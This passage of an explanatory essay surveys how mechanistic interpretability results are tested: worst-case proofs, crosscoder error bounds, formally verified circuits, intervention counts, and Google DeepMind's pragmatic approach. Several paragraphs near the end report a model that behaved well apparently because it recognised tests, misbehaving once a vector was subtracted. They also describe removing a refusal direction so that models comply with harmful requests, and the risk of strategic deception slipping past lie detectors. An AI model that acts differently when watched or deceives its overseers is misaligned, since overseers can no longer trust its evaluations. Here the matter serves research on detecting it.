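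Each proof uses the weights to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Where the explanation does not determine a value, the calculation assumes the possible value that would lower accuracy most. This is a kind of ablation that uses the worst case instead of zeros or averages. One shortcut uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on the simpler lists that combine the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original list, it is also right on the original. This lets the calculation skip most of the 17 million possible lists.

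| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with cruder addition of worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

Using an explanation therefore reduced the computation needed for a proof by a factor of millions, but weakened the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of a given length, the guarantee was tighter in networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly recommends such proofs for grading any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity. However, in the last two rows of the table, better algebra doubled the guarantee while the explanation stayed the same, so a low bound may be due to a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation.

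The main obstacle is that worst-case errors add up. If 1,000 components each contribute an error of 0.01 in a random direction, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof that doesn't use the directions can only guarantee that the total is at most 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately, the provable error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

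*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. It starts from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. The error after each layer is at most

(largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference) × (error before the layer) + (new error made in the layer)

If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. For a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, the resulting guarantee is informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features contribute to the same neuron's input. An extra training penalty raised the strongest feature's share of that input from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss in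 reconstruction quality, which should make later proofs tighter.

Other researchers settle for a guarantee that covers only small changes to particular inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give an image classifier and a candidate circuit a shared input, then use verification software to prove that no small change to the image makes their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. When searching for a circuit, they remove a component only if the proof still succeeds without it.

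| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the neighbourhood | Time, sampling | Time, proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 17 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 10 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The proved circuits hold in 100 per cent of cases by construction, so their size is more informative. On CIFAR-10 they have 19 components, only slightly more than the 16 in the sampled circuits. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works with every replacement activation the network could produce in the neighbourhood, so they don't have to choose between zeros and averages. Under certain conditions, the two guarantees together ensure that every group of components in the final circuit is needed, so it cannot contain a pair that cancel each other out. However,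 verification software cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and a small neighbourhood of an image is a much narrower domain than all prompts of a given kind.

There may be a middle way between averages and proofs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes explanations in a formal language, from which an algorithm estimates the network's average behaviour. These explanations may be as large as the network and unreadable to people. The estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same effort. Sampling is poor at measuring rare events, since a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs takes about a billion samples to see. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that the centre hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe. The centre has matched sampling on some problems involving random products, but it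 would consider it a major breakthrough to do so for one 432-parameter network in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks.

### Whether these are the right standards

Engineers developed most of these tests for models that only have to predict, so passing them may not confirm a mechanism. Held-out prediction and residual analysis cannot confirm one, as the toy network's two wirings showed.

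He and colleagues show that interventions change the situation, and calculate by how much. Let D be the average evidence that one experiment provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false, measured as a KL divergence. If D is zero, no amount of data will establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs on average at least

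ln(1/α) / D

experiments. They built a recurrent and a feedforward network with the same input-output behaviour at a given delay, so D was zero for anyone limited to that behaviour. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

For circuits, suppose the claim is that some set of three heads succeeds on more than 90 per cent of swaps, with α at 5 per cent. Testing this takes at least about 180 interventions if the best set succeeds on 95 per cent of swaps, and about 5,200 if it succeeds on 91 per cent. Estimating the success rate from a fixed batch of prompts is common and takes less computation, but it is unreliable. With 100 prompts, this method accepted claims 38 per cent of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

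He and colleagues registered 223 claims of this form about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them with between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set would do takes more interventions, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. For all pairs of heads in a model, this took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. These results answer the objection for claims about which components can carry a piece of information. The certificates don't cover claims about the algorithm that produced the information, which need further experiments.

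Required tests need not stifle exploration, because they apply to what a researcher claims at the end and don't restrict how the researcher got the idea. In the Alignment Forum comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a Google DeepMind post that asks researchers to justify projects by their expected impact, one reader argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted the uses of his theory. Someone could make the same argument against a long list of required tests. But the certificates that He et al. propose count only evidence collected after someone proposes a candidate, so they remain valid whatever search produced it. A researcher can follow hunches and discard failures, then test the result on fresh prompts. In early notes, the researcher can call a circuit a hypothesis.

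The most serious challenge to measures of fit is the argument that usefulness on a practical task is a better test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, makes this argument. The company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but afterwards could not say what a lower but still substantial error meant. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on autoencoder features to generalize better to new kinds of data, and mostly found that they did not. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and works at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

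The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. Researchers used a single pair of prompts to make a vector associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

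Much of this agrees with Ljung, who also judges a model by its intended use. Google DeepMind counts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a practical task. One of its examples is the claim that refusals depend on a single direction, which predicts that removing the direction will make a model comply with harmful requests. The claim held when He and colleagues tested it in five models with 120 to 200 queries each. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91 per cent to at most 1.4 per cent.

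A practical task still needs controls. Subtracting a vector might cause misbehaviour by damaging the model in ways unrelated to what the vector is thought to represent, and Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same length would help to show whether such damage explains the misbehaviour.

People can also optimize for the task and lose sight of the goal. In Google DeepMind's example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review, endorses the pragmatic approach but sees this as its main risk. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric end up pursuing only the metric. Google DeepMind replies that researchers should keep trying to refute their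 own results, change the distribution, and replace any task that no longer tracks the goal. That is sound advice, but today's tasks involve today's models, and the team is mainly concerned with future models that may differ in important ways. A good score on a current task tests a method only on data of the same kind, so it may not hold for those models.
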